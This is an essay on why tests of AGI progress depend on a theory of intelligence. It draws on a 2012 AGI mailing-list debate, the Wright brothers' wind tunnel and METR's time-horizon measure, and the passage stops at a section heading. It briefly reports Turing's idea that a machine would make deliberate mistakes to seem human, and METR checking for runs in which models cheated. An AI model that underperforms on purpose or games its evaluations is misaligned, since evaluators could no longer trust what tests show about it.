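# How theories of intelligence determine what counts as evidence of progress toward AGI

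## What makes a test result evidence of progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broad mental ability at roughly the human level or above, though exactly what such a machine would have to be able to do is disputed. Laboratories, investors and governments want to know how close existing systems are to AGI, and the common way to find out is to test them. A good score is evidence of progress toward AGI only if doing well on the test requires something that general intelligence also requires. To judge whether it does, one needs a theory of intelligence, which is an account of what intelligence consists of and what a system must have to possess it.

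In June 2012 three members of a mailing list on AGI argued about how to test progress. Mike Tintner, a critic of the projects on the list, accused its members of being Don Quixotes who would not subject their ideas to any real empirical test, which he said a proper technological field insists on. Jim Bromer, who was planning a small program of his own, found the demand reasonable but asked what a real test could be when nobody knew how to write a program that learned as people do. Goertzel, who was building an AGI system called OpenCog with a team, replied, "Tests of incremental progress are often theory-dependent though." He gave the example of the wind tunnel in which Wilbur and Orville Wright measured the forces on small model wings before they built their powered aeroplane. He said those tests were meaningful to the brothers but not to sceptics who doubted their understanding of aerodynamics.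 Similarly, his own team's latest work on navigation looked relevant in the light of its theory but might look meaningless in the light of another. The field had no unified way to test early systems because it had no single accepted theory.

Bromer proposed that programmers define very simple tests for their own programs, and that other, "sympathetic" programmers then vary the objects and problems a little to see whether each program still works. This is a fair check on whether a program has merely memorised its task. It depends on sympathetic testers, though, because an unsympathetic one may doubt that the task has much to do with intelligence.

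A result is theory-dependent, in Goertzel's sense, if its weight as evidence changes with the theory someone uses to interpret it. Disputes over such results often involve a designer and a sceptic. The designer builds a system or test on a theory of intelligence and uses that theory to interpret the results. The sceptic doubts the theory, and so doubts that the results show what the designer thinks they show.

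### Arrival and progress

Goertzel's remark concerned only incremental progress. A test can be meant to show that a machine has reached AGI (an arrival test) or that it is nearer to AGI than its predecessors but not there yet (a progress test). In *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008), Goertzel had written that it is "not so hard" to tell when one has achieved human-level AGI, but that assessing partial progress is "a much subtler matter". *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) listed some obvious candidates for an arrival test, such as fooling judges in a text conversation (the Turing test) or getting a robot through university under the same marking as everyone else. AGI researchers disagreed about which candidate was best but broadly agreed that such goals made sense. Nobody had a comparable list of tests for a machine 25 or 50 per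 cent of the way to human-level AGI.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which Goertzel recommended to the mailing list, came to a similar view. It found no consensus on what general intelligence is, but suggested that researchers could agree on a pragmatic goal. The goal came from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, who said human-level AI implied that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. The paper found "no obvious way to formulate a precise measure" of progress toward that goal.

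Progress toward AGI is harder to recognise than its arrival. If one machine learned thousands of different jobs, few onlookers would need a theory before they were impressed. A progress test measures some lesser ability, so somebody must explain why a machine with that ability is on its way to AGI. A child who manages picture books will probably read novels some years later, because most children do. But no one has watched a machine develop into an AGI, and the correlations that psychologists find among human abilities may not hold for machines. In the discussion below the 2011 essay, Goertzel pointed out that people who are good at verbal analogies tend to be good at many other useful things, whereas the programs that then solved analogy problems reasonably well could do nothing else of use.

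Goertzel wrote or co-wrote all of these pieces, as well as a survey in *Artificial General Intelligence* that draws the same contrast (Goertzel, 2014), so they count as fewer than four independent opinions. Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories was less confident that researchers would recognize AGI when it arrived. He wrote in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* that when outsiders ask AGI researchers how they will know they have succeeded, the researchers collectively have to answer that they do not yet know. People still propose new tests for arrival. In *how to test for artificial general intelligence*, Andrew Ng proposed the "Turing-AGI Test", hoping that the hype would cool if every current system failed it. The claim that progress toward AGI is hard to measure has support from outside Goertzel's work. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind still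 found no clear framework for measuring it.

Even a cautious measure of progress can depend on a theory of intelligence. Adams and colleagues listed human competencies, from perception to social interaction, and suggested as a rule of thumb that a system's creators could claim interesting progress if it did well on tasks covering 25 per cent of the areas, very substantial progress at 50 per cent, and could say they were almost there at 90 per cent. The rule makes sense if abilities add up, so that half of them are worth roughly half of the whole. Someone who believes that intelligence arises from the interaction of its parts has no reason to accept it. Adams and colleagues did not specify the order in which a machine should acquire the competencies, because some approaches start from perception and movement and others from language and logic. Researchers who start from language and logic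 would therefore count a program that reasons well but cannot see as a good start, while those who start from perception and movement would say it had skipped the foundations.

### How much a pass should move a reader

Statisticians and philosophers have a standard way of saying how strong a piece of evidence is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* the starting point is that one judges a hypothesis by how likely it makes the evidence. To compare two hypotheses, one divides the probability of the result under the first by its probability under the second, a number that Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* introduces as the Bayes factor. For a progress test this likelihood ratio is

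probability of a pass if there has been progress ÷ probability of a pass if there has not.

A ratio of 1 means that the result is worthless as evidence. To update, one multiplies the prior odds of progress by the ratio.

In the coffee test, a robot must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues based the test on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever do this. They judged it "extremely difficult to cheat" because the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. Other researchers thought that narrow AI, a system built for one task or a small family of tasks, could pass without the ability the test is meant to detect. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, was a narrow system that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could not apply that skill to anything else without heavy reprogramming.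 According to Goertzel and Wigmore, some researchers see each practical test of this sort as the crux of the whole problem, while others think narrow methods could probably pass it.

Invented numbers can illustrate how the two views differ. Before the trial, both readers think there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot is real progress toward AGI, and both think a system that is real progress would pass 80 per cent of the time. Under Theory A, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen takes general learning ability, so a system that is not real progress would pass only 5 per cent of the time. Under Theory B, a large enough stock of special-purpose routines would be enough, so such a system would pass 60 per cent of the time.

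| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of progress before the test | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of a pass with progress | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a pass without progress | 5% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 16 | 1.33 |
| Probability of progress after a pass | 80% | 25% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such robots, 200 embody real progress, and 160 of those pass. Under theory A, 40 of the other 800 also pass, so 160 of the 200 passes are genuine, or 80 per cent. Under theory B, 480 of the 800 also pass, so 160 of the 640 passes are genuine, or 25 per cent. The readers started from the same prior, saw the same robot make coffee and calculated correctly, but their estimates of the probability that it embodies real progress differ by 55 percentage points.

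The logic of evidence allows this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* notes that scientists generally agree on likelihoods in many contexts. When they disagree, we have to specify whose likelihoods we are using, but the rules still apply to each person separately.

A failure lowers confidence more for a reader who trusts the test. The believer in theory A drops from 20 to 5 per cent, while the believer in theory B drops only to about 11. After a pass, an onlooker who initially gave the two theories even chances should be at 38 per cent, not at the midpoint between 80 and 25, which is about 52. A pass was likelier under theory B (64 per cent, against 20 per cent under theory A), so it is some evidence that the test was easy, and the onlooker should now favour theory B by about three to one.

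All the disagreement in the table comes from one row, the chance of a pass without progress. (Theories can also disagree about the row above it. Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that a half-built AGI might do worse on tests than simpler programs.) Researchers could in principle measure the chance of a pass without progress by trying narrow methods on the test, but Goertzel and Wigmore saw no way to do this except to have many people try very hard over a long time. Until that happens, each reader estimates the number from theory.

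Other sciences also rely on theory to interpret their instruments. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the credibility of an image from a microscope or a particle detector rests on a theoretical understanding of how the machine produced it. Two biologists who disagree about a cell can both trust the optics of the microscope, but in AGI research the justification for trusting a test is often the designer's theory of intelligence, which is what the sceptic rejects.

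### Definitions, faulty tests and evidence

Two other complaints about AGI testing are easy to confuse with theory-dependence. One is that people mean different things by the term. After OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, George Musser collected several meanings in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, since they could do things for which nobody had directly trained them. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact and would learn more from far less reading. Much of their disagreement is about what "general" requires, and giving each meaning its own name would resolve that part. Both men could then agree that today's systems have one property and lack the other. Separate names would not settle the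 disagreement between the two readers of the coffee test. Even if both accept Nilsson's definition in full, including the part about paid jobs, one still believes the robot has probably brought AGI closer and the other believes it probably has not, because they differ about what it takes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

The other complaint is that many tests are badly made. Most of them are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A good benchmark needs construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles presenting these benchmarks offered any evidence of it, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests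 when comparing results. Of the definitions the articles gave for the ability being measured, 47.8 per cent were contested. Some of the faults are mundane. For example, if a benchmark reuses questions from an exam that bans calculators, examiners will have chosen the numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how a model handles large numbers.

A designer and a sceptic can usually agree to repair faults like that by correcting the wrong answers, keeping the questions secret and drawing a fairer sample. The coffee example assumed that all of this had been done. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) similarly separates the reliability of a benchmark, which leaked questions and annotators' mistakes can damage, from the capability that one wants to estimate from it. More tests improve reliability, since unrelated errors tend to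 cancel out, but they help much less in ruling out theory B. If the same collection of special-purpose routines can both make the coffee and lay the table, an adherent of theory B learns almost nothing new when the system passes the second test, while an adherent of theory A may count it as further strong evidence. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) raises this difficulty against an argument in *Nature* that language models have already shown general intelligence by passing a series of ever harder tests. Such a series can establish the conclusion only if each test measures the capacity that people take it to measure.

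When someone games a test, it can be unclear whether the test is faulty or people disagree about what intelligence is. Adams and colleagues worried that someone might pass a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", a program that identifies each task and runs a specialised routine for it. Most AGI researchers would consider that cheating. But they concede that some people may believe a big switch statement approximates human intelligence well. Anyone who believes this has no reason to object to a robot built that way, and would count each new routine as a step toward AGI.

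## The Wright brothers' wind tunnel tests

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, built the wind tunnel in Goertzel's example after a disappointing summer of glider tests in 1901. They tested their gliders that year and the year before on the sand hills near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. On 27 July 1901 their second glider sailed a little more than 300 feet. "To the onlookers this flight seemed very successful," Wilbur told a society of engineers that September in a lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901). But the pilot had needed the full power of the front rudder to keep the glider from diving into the ground or stalling, while a quarter as much had given better control of the 1900 glider.

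Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer and glider builder, was the most expert visitor to the Wright brothers' camp during the 1901 trials. According to the brothers' *The Early History of the Airplane*, he told them that they had beaten all their predecessors in control and in weight carried per horsepower. The brothers were gloomier about the trials, mainly because the glider's lift had not matched their calculations. On the way home, according to Bradshaw and Lienert's *The Invention of the Airplane*, Wilbur told Orville that nobody would fly for fifty years.

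### The lift equation and the 1901 glider

Engineers of the day calculated the lift of a wing with the equation

L = k × S × V² × C

where L is the lift in pounds, S is the area of the wing in square feet and V is the speed of the air past it in miles per hour. The number k, which they called Smeaton's coefficient, is the force in pounds that a wind of one mile per hour exerts on a flat plate of one square foot facing it squarely. C, the lift coefficient, compares the wing with such a plate. If C is 0.5, the lift on the wing is half the force that the same wind would exert on a flat plate of the same area. C changes with the shape of the wing and with the angle at which it meets the air.

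For example, suppose a wing of 290 square feet meets a 20 mph wind at an angle where C is 0.5. With k at 0.005, the calculated lift is 0.005 × 290 × 400 × 0.5 = 290 pounds. With k at 0.0033, it is about 191 pounds, roughly a third less for the same wing and wind.

Published values of k ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, according to NASA, because the force was hard to measure. The Wrights took 0.005 from Otto Lilienthal, a German who had made about two thousand glides, and they took their values of C from his table for curved wings. Their 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing. The table gave a C of 0.545 at an angle of 3 degrees, so in a 17 mph wind the equation predicts about 243 pounds of lift, just enough for the glider and its pilot, who together weighed 240 pounds. At that angle, however, a 17 mph wind would not hold up even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds. Wilbur put the lift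 at "scarcely one-third" of the calculated amount.

The brothers could infer from a low L that some number on the other side of the equation was wrong, but not which one. In his published lecture, Wilbur suspected that their wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, that k was at least 20 per cent too large, that Lilienthal's C for that angle was nearly 50 per cent too large, and that two stacked wings lifted a little less per square foot than a single wing. Together, the first three corrections lower the prediction to roughly 100 pounds, and the fourth would lower it a little more. These corrections explain the shortfall well enough, but other combinations of errors would too.

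Chanute had reasons to trust Lilienthal's coefficients. In *Octave Chanute to Wilber Wright* (1900), he reported that his own tests with models agreed closely with them. In a letter of 25 September 1901, *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, he worked through one of Lilienthal's reported glides. With k at 0.005, the equation gave 241 pounds of lift for a glider and pilot that weighed 220, which seemed to confirm the coefficients. A rival formula gave a lift of less than half the weight. After making his own measurements, Wilbur decided that Lilienthal's estimate of the lift was about double what was reasonable. He trusted his instruments enough by then to call a similar report of a successful glide "absolutely incredible", assuming the air had really been still.

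### Measuring lift in a wooden box

The brothers began their tests with a bicycle. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (6 October 1901) describes how they laid a wheel flat on a spar in front of the handlebars and mounted two small surfaces on it, a curved one and a flat plate two-thirds its size that faced the wind squarely. According to Lilienthal's table, the two should have balanced with the curved surface at 5 degrees. When the brothers rode at 12 to 15 mph in almost calm air, they had to tilt the curved surface to 18 degrees to balance the plate.

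The wheel was too crude for small angles, so the brothers moved indoors. The National Park Service's *Wind Tunnel Tests, 1901* describes their main tunnel as an open-ended wooden box 6 feet long and 16 inches square inside. A fan drove air through it at about 25 mph, and a honeycomb at the entrance straightened the flow. The tunnel held one of two balances at a time, one for lift and one for drag. According to NASA, the brothers made the lift balance from bicycle spokes and hacksaw blades.

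The lift balance set the model wing against flat plates in the same wind. The model sat on an upper crossbeam and the plates on a lower one, and both beams hung on arms of length d that turned about the same upright axles. The lift on the model turned the axles one way and the drag of the plates turned them back. The brothers then moved the upper arms back in line with the tunnel, so that the drag of the model had no leverage. A pointer showed the angle a at which the lower arms came to rest. NASA derives the result as follows:

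1. At rest, the two turning forces are equal: L × d = D × d × sin a, where D is the drag of the plates. So sin a = L ÷ D.
2. The lift on the model is k × V² × (area of model) × C. The drag of the plates is k × V² × (area of plates), because the coefficient of a flat plate is 1.
3. Dividing one by the other leaves C = sin a × (area of plates ÷ area of model).

Both k and V cancel. The plates had a total area of 8 square inches and most of the models had an area of 6, so for those models a reading of 30 degrees would mean a C of 0.5 × 8 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. In the glider trials, the brothers could measure only the product of k and C, which also included any error in the wind gauge. The balance measured C without relying on k, so two engineers who disagreed about Smeaton's coefficient could accept the same value of C.

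They still needed k to predict the lift of a real glider. NASA says the brothers got their value, 0.0033, from measurements on their kites and gliders. Wilbur's letters give a slightly different account. He noticed that the measurements of Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, came to about two-thirds of Smeaton's value and that the US Weather Bureau's were similar, and he saw no good reason to use more than 0.0033. He then found that this value, with a C from the new instrument, agreed well with what he had seen at Kitty Hawk. The modern value is 0.00326.

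The tunnel tests also changed his mind about Lilienthal. On 6 October he was "absolutely certain" that Lilienthal's table was very seriously in error. Ten days later, in another letter to Chanute, he thought Lilienthal "very much nearer the truth" than the brothers had supposed. According to NASA, the table was right for Lilienthal's own wings, which were fairly short and elliptical, but misleading for the long, thin rectangular wings the Wrights were building.

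Sources differ on how many models the brothers tested. The National Park Service puts the number at more than 200. NASA says they made between 100 and 200 for quick trials and chose about 30 for detailed tests, changing one feature at a time. The brothers wrote that they tabulated measurements of nearly 50 surfaces at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2½ degrees.

The Wrights doubted their balance when it seemed to show more pressure on a square plate at 30 degrees than at 45, contrary to all previous measurements. To check, they built a weathervane with two flat plates fixed at 80 degrees to each other, so that each met the wind at 40 degrees when the vane pointed straight into it. If the older tables were right and pressure rose with the angle, the wind would push the vane back to the centre whenever it strayed. If the new tables were right, a vane that strayed by one degree would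 have more pressure on the plate at 39 degrees than on the one at 41, and would swing further out until the plates stood at about 30 and 50 degrees. The vane swung out, as the new tables predicted. The likelihood ratio was large because the two tables predicted opposite movements, and the result did not depend on the accuracy of the balance.

### From a strip of steel to a full-size glider

To treat a reading on a 6-square-inch strip of steel as evidence about a 308-square-foot wing, more than 7,000 times the area, the brothers had to assume that C depends on a wing's shape and angle and hardly at all on its size, and that lift grows in proportion to area and to the square of speed. They had some evidence against these assumptions. Wilbur reported in his lecture that a large machine held still in the wind near the ground lifted much less than their laboratory experiments suggested, though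 the gap seemed much smaller when the machine was gliding.

They also had to assume that air from a fan acts on a wing as the open air does. Chanute believed that experimenters got about 0.005 for k in natural wind and 0.003 in still air, which would make indoor figures a poor guide to the forces on a glider outdoors. Wilbur replied that gusts raise the force on a tilted surface and on a plate facing the wind in the same proportion, so the ratio of the two forces should stay the same. He thought gusts also made the instruments overshoot, which might explain the higher outdoor figures. Indoors, a person standing several feet downwind of the instrument could seriously affect the reading, so he and Orville enclosed it in a trough with a glass cover.

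Lastly, the Wrights had to estimate how shapes between the ones they had tested would perform. The wing of their next glider, in 1902, matched none of the models. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Winging it?* leaves open whether the brothers were being secretive or made an intuitive leap that they never wrote down. Goertzel was right to call their understanding "partly intuitive".

Chanute, in *Chanute Experiments*, thought that an experiment needed a full-sized machine with a rider to be truly instructive, since models "seldom fly twice alike in the open air". A tunnel removes much of that variation, but an engineer who agreed with him could still have given little weight to tests on strips of steel. The brothers tested their tunnel results in the air, making nearly 1,000 glides in September and October 1902, several of them longer than 600 feet. In a passage quoted by JF Ptak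 Science Books (2008), they said these flights demonstrated "the accuracy of the laboratory work" as well as their system of balance. According to the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, a history website, nobody before them had checked such data against an aircraft in flight.

The 1902 machine also had a new tail and its pilots had more practice, so its long glides are not a clean test of the tables. The propellers for the powered machine of 1903 were a better test, because the brothers treated a propeller as a wing moving in a spiral and designed theirs from calculation alone. They reported that 66 per cent of the engine's power became useful work, about a third more than earlier builders had achieved. Tables that were wrong about wings would have been unlikely to produce such a good propeller at the first attempt.

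### Maxim's engine and Langley's models

Other inventors had their own results and different ideas about what those results proved. Hiram Maxim, known for inventing a machine gun, recalled that when he started, his contemporaries generally did not believe a large heavier-than-air machine could lift itself by its own power. In 1894 he ran a four-ton steam-powered aircraft with a wingspan of over a hundred feet along an 1,800-foot track. According to Bradshaw and Lienert, it struggled two feet into the air and broke a guard rail, and Maxim shut it down and never tested it again.

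If the obstacle to flight was getting enough power to lift a heavy machine, rising two feet was an important result. Wilbur conceded as much in his lecture. He described an 8,000-pound machine, evidently Maxim's, that had left the ground, and he said engineers already knew how to build wings and engines good enough to fly. But he thought the machine had failed because nobody could balance or steer it. He considered this the main unsolved problem, and a run along a guarded track could hardly provide evidence about it.

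Langley had come closer to flight than Maxim. In 1896 his unpiloted, steam-driven models flew over the Potomac River. He wrote in an article reprinted by the Library of America (2013) that he had completed "the demonstration of the practicability of mechanical flight", and that others could develop it commercially. He considered the principle proved and the remaining work to be engineering. The Wrights thought the main question was still open, because flying a model did not show whether a person could keep a machine balanced in gusts.

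Langley went on to build a full-size machine for the US government, but it failed twice in 1903, falling into the river at launch each time. An editorial headed "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", reproduced by an internet user called AernaLingus, called one attempt a "ridiculous fiasco" that only the inventor and his assistants could have failed to expect. Langley blamed the launching gear. *The Langley Aerodrome* explains that his machine needed a good deal of speed before its wings could carry it, so a fault in the launch could have ruined a sound aircraft. The aircraft could equally have been too weak. An observer at the river could not easily tell which was the cause, so people interpreted the failures, like the earlier successes, according to their views of the machine.

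### Testing functions and testing whole aircraft

Bradshaw and Lienert thought this difficulty explained why the Wrights needed only four years when others had made slow progress for nearly a century. Most inventors built a complete aircraft and tested how far it flew. Only four of 39 craft that people other than the Wrights tested up to 1906 flew further than 300 feet. If a glider flies 80 feet, its builder cannot tell whether the two wings, the tail at the back or an updraught was responsible. There are also too many designs to try, since Bradshaw and Lienert counted 12,960,000 combinations of nine features that early builders varied, such as the number of wings and the position of the tail.

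On this account, the Wrights instead looked for a way to perform each function that flight requires. An aircraft needs enough lift to overcome its weight, enough thrust to overcome drag, and control in three axes. They used a 5-foot kite to test their method of twisting the wings for sideways balance, measured lift in the wind tunnel, and designed the propellers separately. Each measurement concerned one function, and they could tell directly from it how to improve that function.

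The Wrights also tested whole gliders, and without the failure of the 1901 machine they might never have doubted the published lift tables. Some problems appeared only when the parts were combined. When the brothers flew a glider as a kite, twisting the wings seemed to turn it in the direction they expected. In free flight it turned the other way, because the wing at the steeper angle met more resistance, slowed down and dropped. A fixed tail made the problem worse and even dangerous. The brothers solved it with a movable rudder that worked together with the wings, a solution that measuring lift alone would not have suggested. Psychologists also disagree about where the brothers' advantage lay. *Flying bicycles* (2005) attributes much of it to their use of analogy, such as thinking of a propeller as a wing, and to their skill at finding counterexamples to arguments.

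Bradshaw and Lienert concede that the Wrights inherited their list of functions from earlier work. George Cayley had separated lift from propulsion in 1799. Maxim and Langley could have disputed how much a good wing mattered, but not that an aeroplane needs lift. Bradshaw and Lienert suggest that builders of complex programs, such as speech recognisers, might also work function by function, though they would first have to find out what the functions are.

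### The case against flight

The best-known sceptic was Simon Newcomb, an astronomer with an international reputation. The newspaper article *The Prospects for Flying* summarised one of his arguments, that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. Newcomb therefore predicted in 1901 that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would "carry nothing heavier than an insect" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Down to Earth*, 2009).

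The geometry is correct, and the Wrights had met the same difficulty as boys, when each larger copy of a toy helicopter flew worse than the last. But the geometry does not rule out a large flying machine. By the lift equation, a machine with twice the weight on each square foot of wing can stay up if it flies about 41 per cent faster or has a better-shaped wing, and if its engine is light enough. Newcomb's conclusion covered only "known" substances, machines and forms of force, so it depended on what engineers had at the time, and engines were quickly getting lighter. When Chanute introduced Wilbur's lecture in September 1901, he said that the lightest steam motor had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier and that some now weighed 10.

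Newcomb's other argument was about landing. In an October 1903 passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he imagined an aeroplane moving at several hundred feet per second and asked how it could stop without wrecking itself, since only its speed kept it up. This was a fair question about so fast a machine, but Wilbur had already published an answer for a slow one. In 1900, he and Orville had repeatedly landed their glider at more than 20 mph, about 30 feet per second, while lying face down on it, without hurting themselves or damaging the glider.

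George Melville, the US Navy's engineer-in-chief, also thought in 1901 that confident predictions of success were unwarranted. His position was reasonable given what was publicly known. Maxim had given up, Lilienthal was dead, and the Wrights wrote that most people classed believers in flight with the inventors of perpetual motion.

The tunnel results probably would not have changed Newcomb's mind. His argument did not depend on a particular value of C, and a better wing would have only partly addressed his concern about weight without addressing his concern about landing.

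### Who saw the results

Goertzel's remark about sceptics suggests that they had seen the results and shrugged. The letters suggest that hardly anyone had seen them.

Chanute had seen the figures. Wilbur enclosed a first chart with his letter of 16 October 1901, and in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1902), written on New Year's Day, Chanute offered to compute the results during a holiday in California. *Wilbur and Orville Wright*, a chronology by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, records that Wilbur sent him data sheets with instructions for the calculations on 5 January, and a photograph and description of the lift balance two weeks later. Others close to the brothers may have seen some of the figures, but these letters show no other outsider handling the tables.

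The public knew about the experiments. Wilbur's lecture appeared in print in December 1901, and *Scientific American* published an account of the gliding trials the following February. But the lecture described the laboratory work as unfinished and gave only a few general findings. Later the brothers became more guarded. In another letter to Octave Chanute, in July 1903, Wilbur asked him not to publish how the tail worked, because French and German law would void a patent on anything already in print. In 1905 the brothers also asked friends to keep that season's flights secret. The letters between Wilbur and Chanute came out in 1953, in the collected papers listed in the Commission's *Wright Brothers Bibliography*.

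None of these sources describes a sceptic who examined the tunnel data and rejected them, and nothing in print would have allowed Newcomb or Melville to do so. Goertzel's remark is better read as a guess about what such sceptics would have said, and the guess is only partly convincing. The tables rested on an equation that the brothers' rivals also used, and the balance had removed the most disputed number from it. A doubter could have questioned whether results from small models applied to large wings, but could have understood the measurements without adopting a theory peculiar to the Wrights. Chanute, who had defended the old coefficients, did not need to adopt one, and the National Park Service reports that he marvelled at the speed and accuracy of the new work.

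Chanute's response to the Wrights' control system is closer to what Goertzel had in mind. He watched their gliders fly, but according to Bradshaw and Lienert he never appreciated the importance of active control. In his own designs he wanted the wings to shift automatically when a gust struck, with the operator intervening only to steer or land. The Wrights solved the problem of balance by leaving it to the pilot, which someone with Chanute's aim would have seen as leaving it unsolved. He was a friendly expert who accepted the brothers' lift figures, but even the best evidence for their theory of control did not persuade him.

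### The public flights of 1908

The brothers' first powered flight, on 17 December 1903, lasted 12 seconds, and only five other people saw it. They had invited everyone within five or six miles, but the Wrights wrote that few were willing to stand in a cold wind to watch "another flying machine not fly". By 1905 they were flying 24 miles at a time near Dayton, but still received little publicity.

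In August 1908 Wilbur began to fly before crowds near Le Mans in France, and in September Orville flew for the US Army at Fort Myer, Virginia. Spectators watched a heavy machine take off with a man aboard, bank, circle and land where he chose. They could see that it flew without knowing the value of k or having an opinion about scale models. The flights showed that a person could control such a machine and ended any remaining doubt that the Wrights had one. But spectators could not tell from watching how much of the success was due to the wind tunnel. The brothers' own account of the tunnel work reached magazine readers that September, when their working aeroplane was already news.

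## Tests of task performance and of human abilities

One family of theories holds that a machine is intelligent to the extent that it can do what intelligent people do, whatever goes on inside it. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In his imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

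Counting the interrogators who guess wrong in the imitation game would track a machine's progress in resembling a person, which is not quite the same as progress in ability. A machine can improve its score by hiding something it is good at. Turing saw that doing arithmetic too well could give the machine away, and suggested that it would make deliberate mistakes.

Nilsson thought that human-level machines could do most paid work, so in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005) he proposed replacing the imitation game with an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of paid jobs that machines can do acceptably. A thousand narrow machines with one job each score as well on this test as one machine that has learned a thousand jobs, but Nilsson preferred the single machine and urged researchers to build systems that could be taught. OpenAI's charter (2018) also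 refers to work, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economic value is an awkward measure of progress, because if machines make translation cheap, translation becomes a smaller part of all valuable work, and the machines' share can fall without any of them getting worse.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, defend the general view behind these tests. They argue that evaluators need to measure how broadly a model performs and don't need to assume a hidden trait called intelligence. Their basic measure is a model's average success over a set of tasks, weighted by how likely each task is to come up. They point out that the models with the best scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, are not always the ones people prefer on the comparison site LMArena. This is weak evidence against the puzzles,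 since people may prefer an answer for its tone. Their own measure also depends on which tasks evaluators choose and what probabilities they assign. For example, a robot that can do office work but not housework will score higher if the tasks come from paid jobs than if they come from everything people do in a day.

An average also doesn't show which tasks a model failed. If two models each succeed on half the tasks, one may fail only the hardest while the other fails some trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to look at how success changes with difficulty. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does this mainly for software tasks, and it measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to complete it.

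### METR's time horizon

A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. It does not mean that the model works for that long, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describe the procedure:

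1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
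3. The model attempts each task several times (six in METR's current procedure) inside a harness, the software that determines what it sees, what it may remember and which tools it has. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's successes and failures. The curve gives the chance of success as a function of the logarithm of human time.
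5. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

One can write the curve as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 60 minutes and b at 1, the chance of success is 80 per cent on a 15-minute task, 50 per cent on a one-hour task and 33 per cent on a two-hour task.

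Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the doubling time for models released in 2024 and 2025 closer to three and a half months, which means a tenfold increase each year instead of 3.3-fold.

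The later values are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left few failures from which to estimate its limit. In May 2026 the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was about 16 hours, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR published its next evaluations that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a new suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Those figures are third-hand, so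 the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, with its wide interval, is safer to quote.

### Does human time measure the right difficulty?

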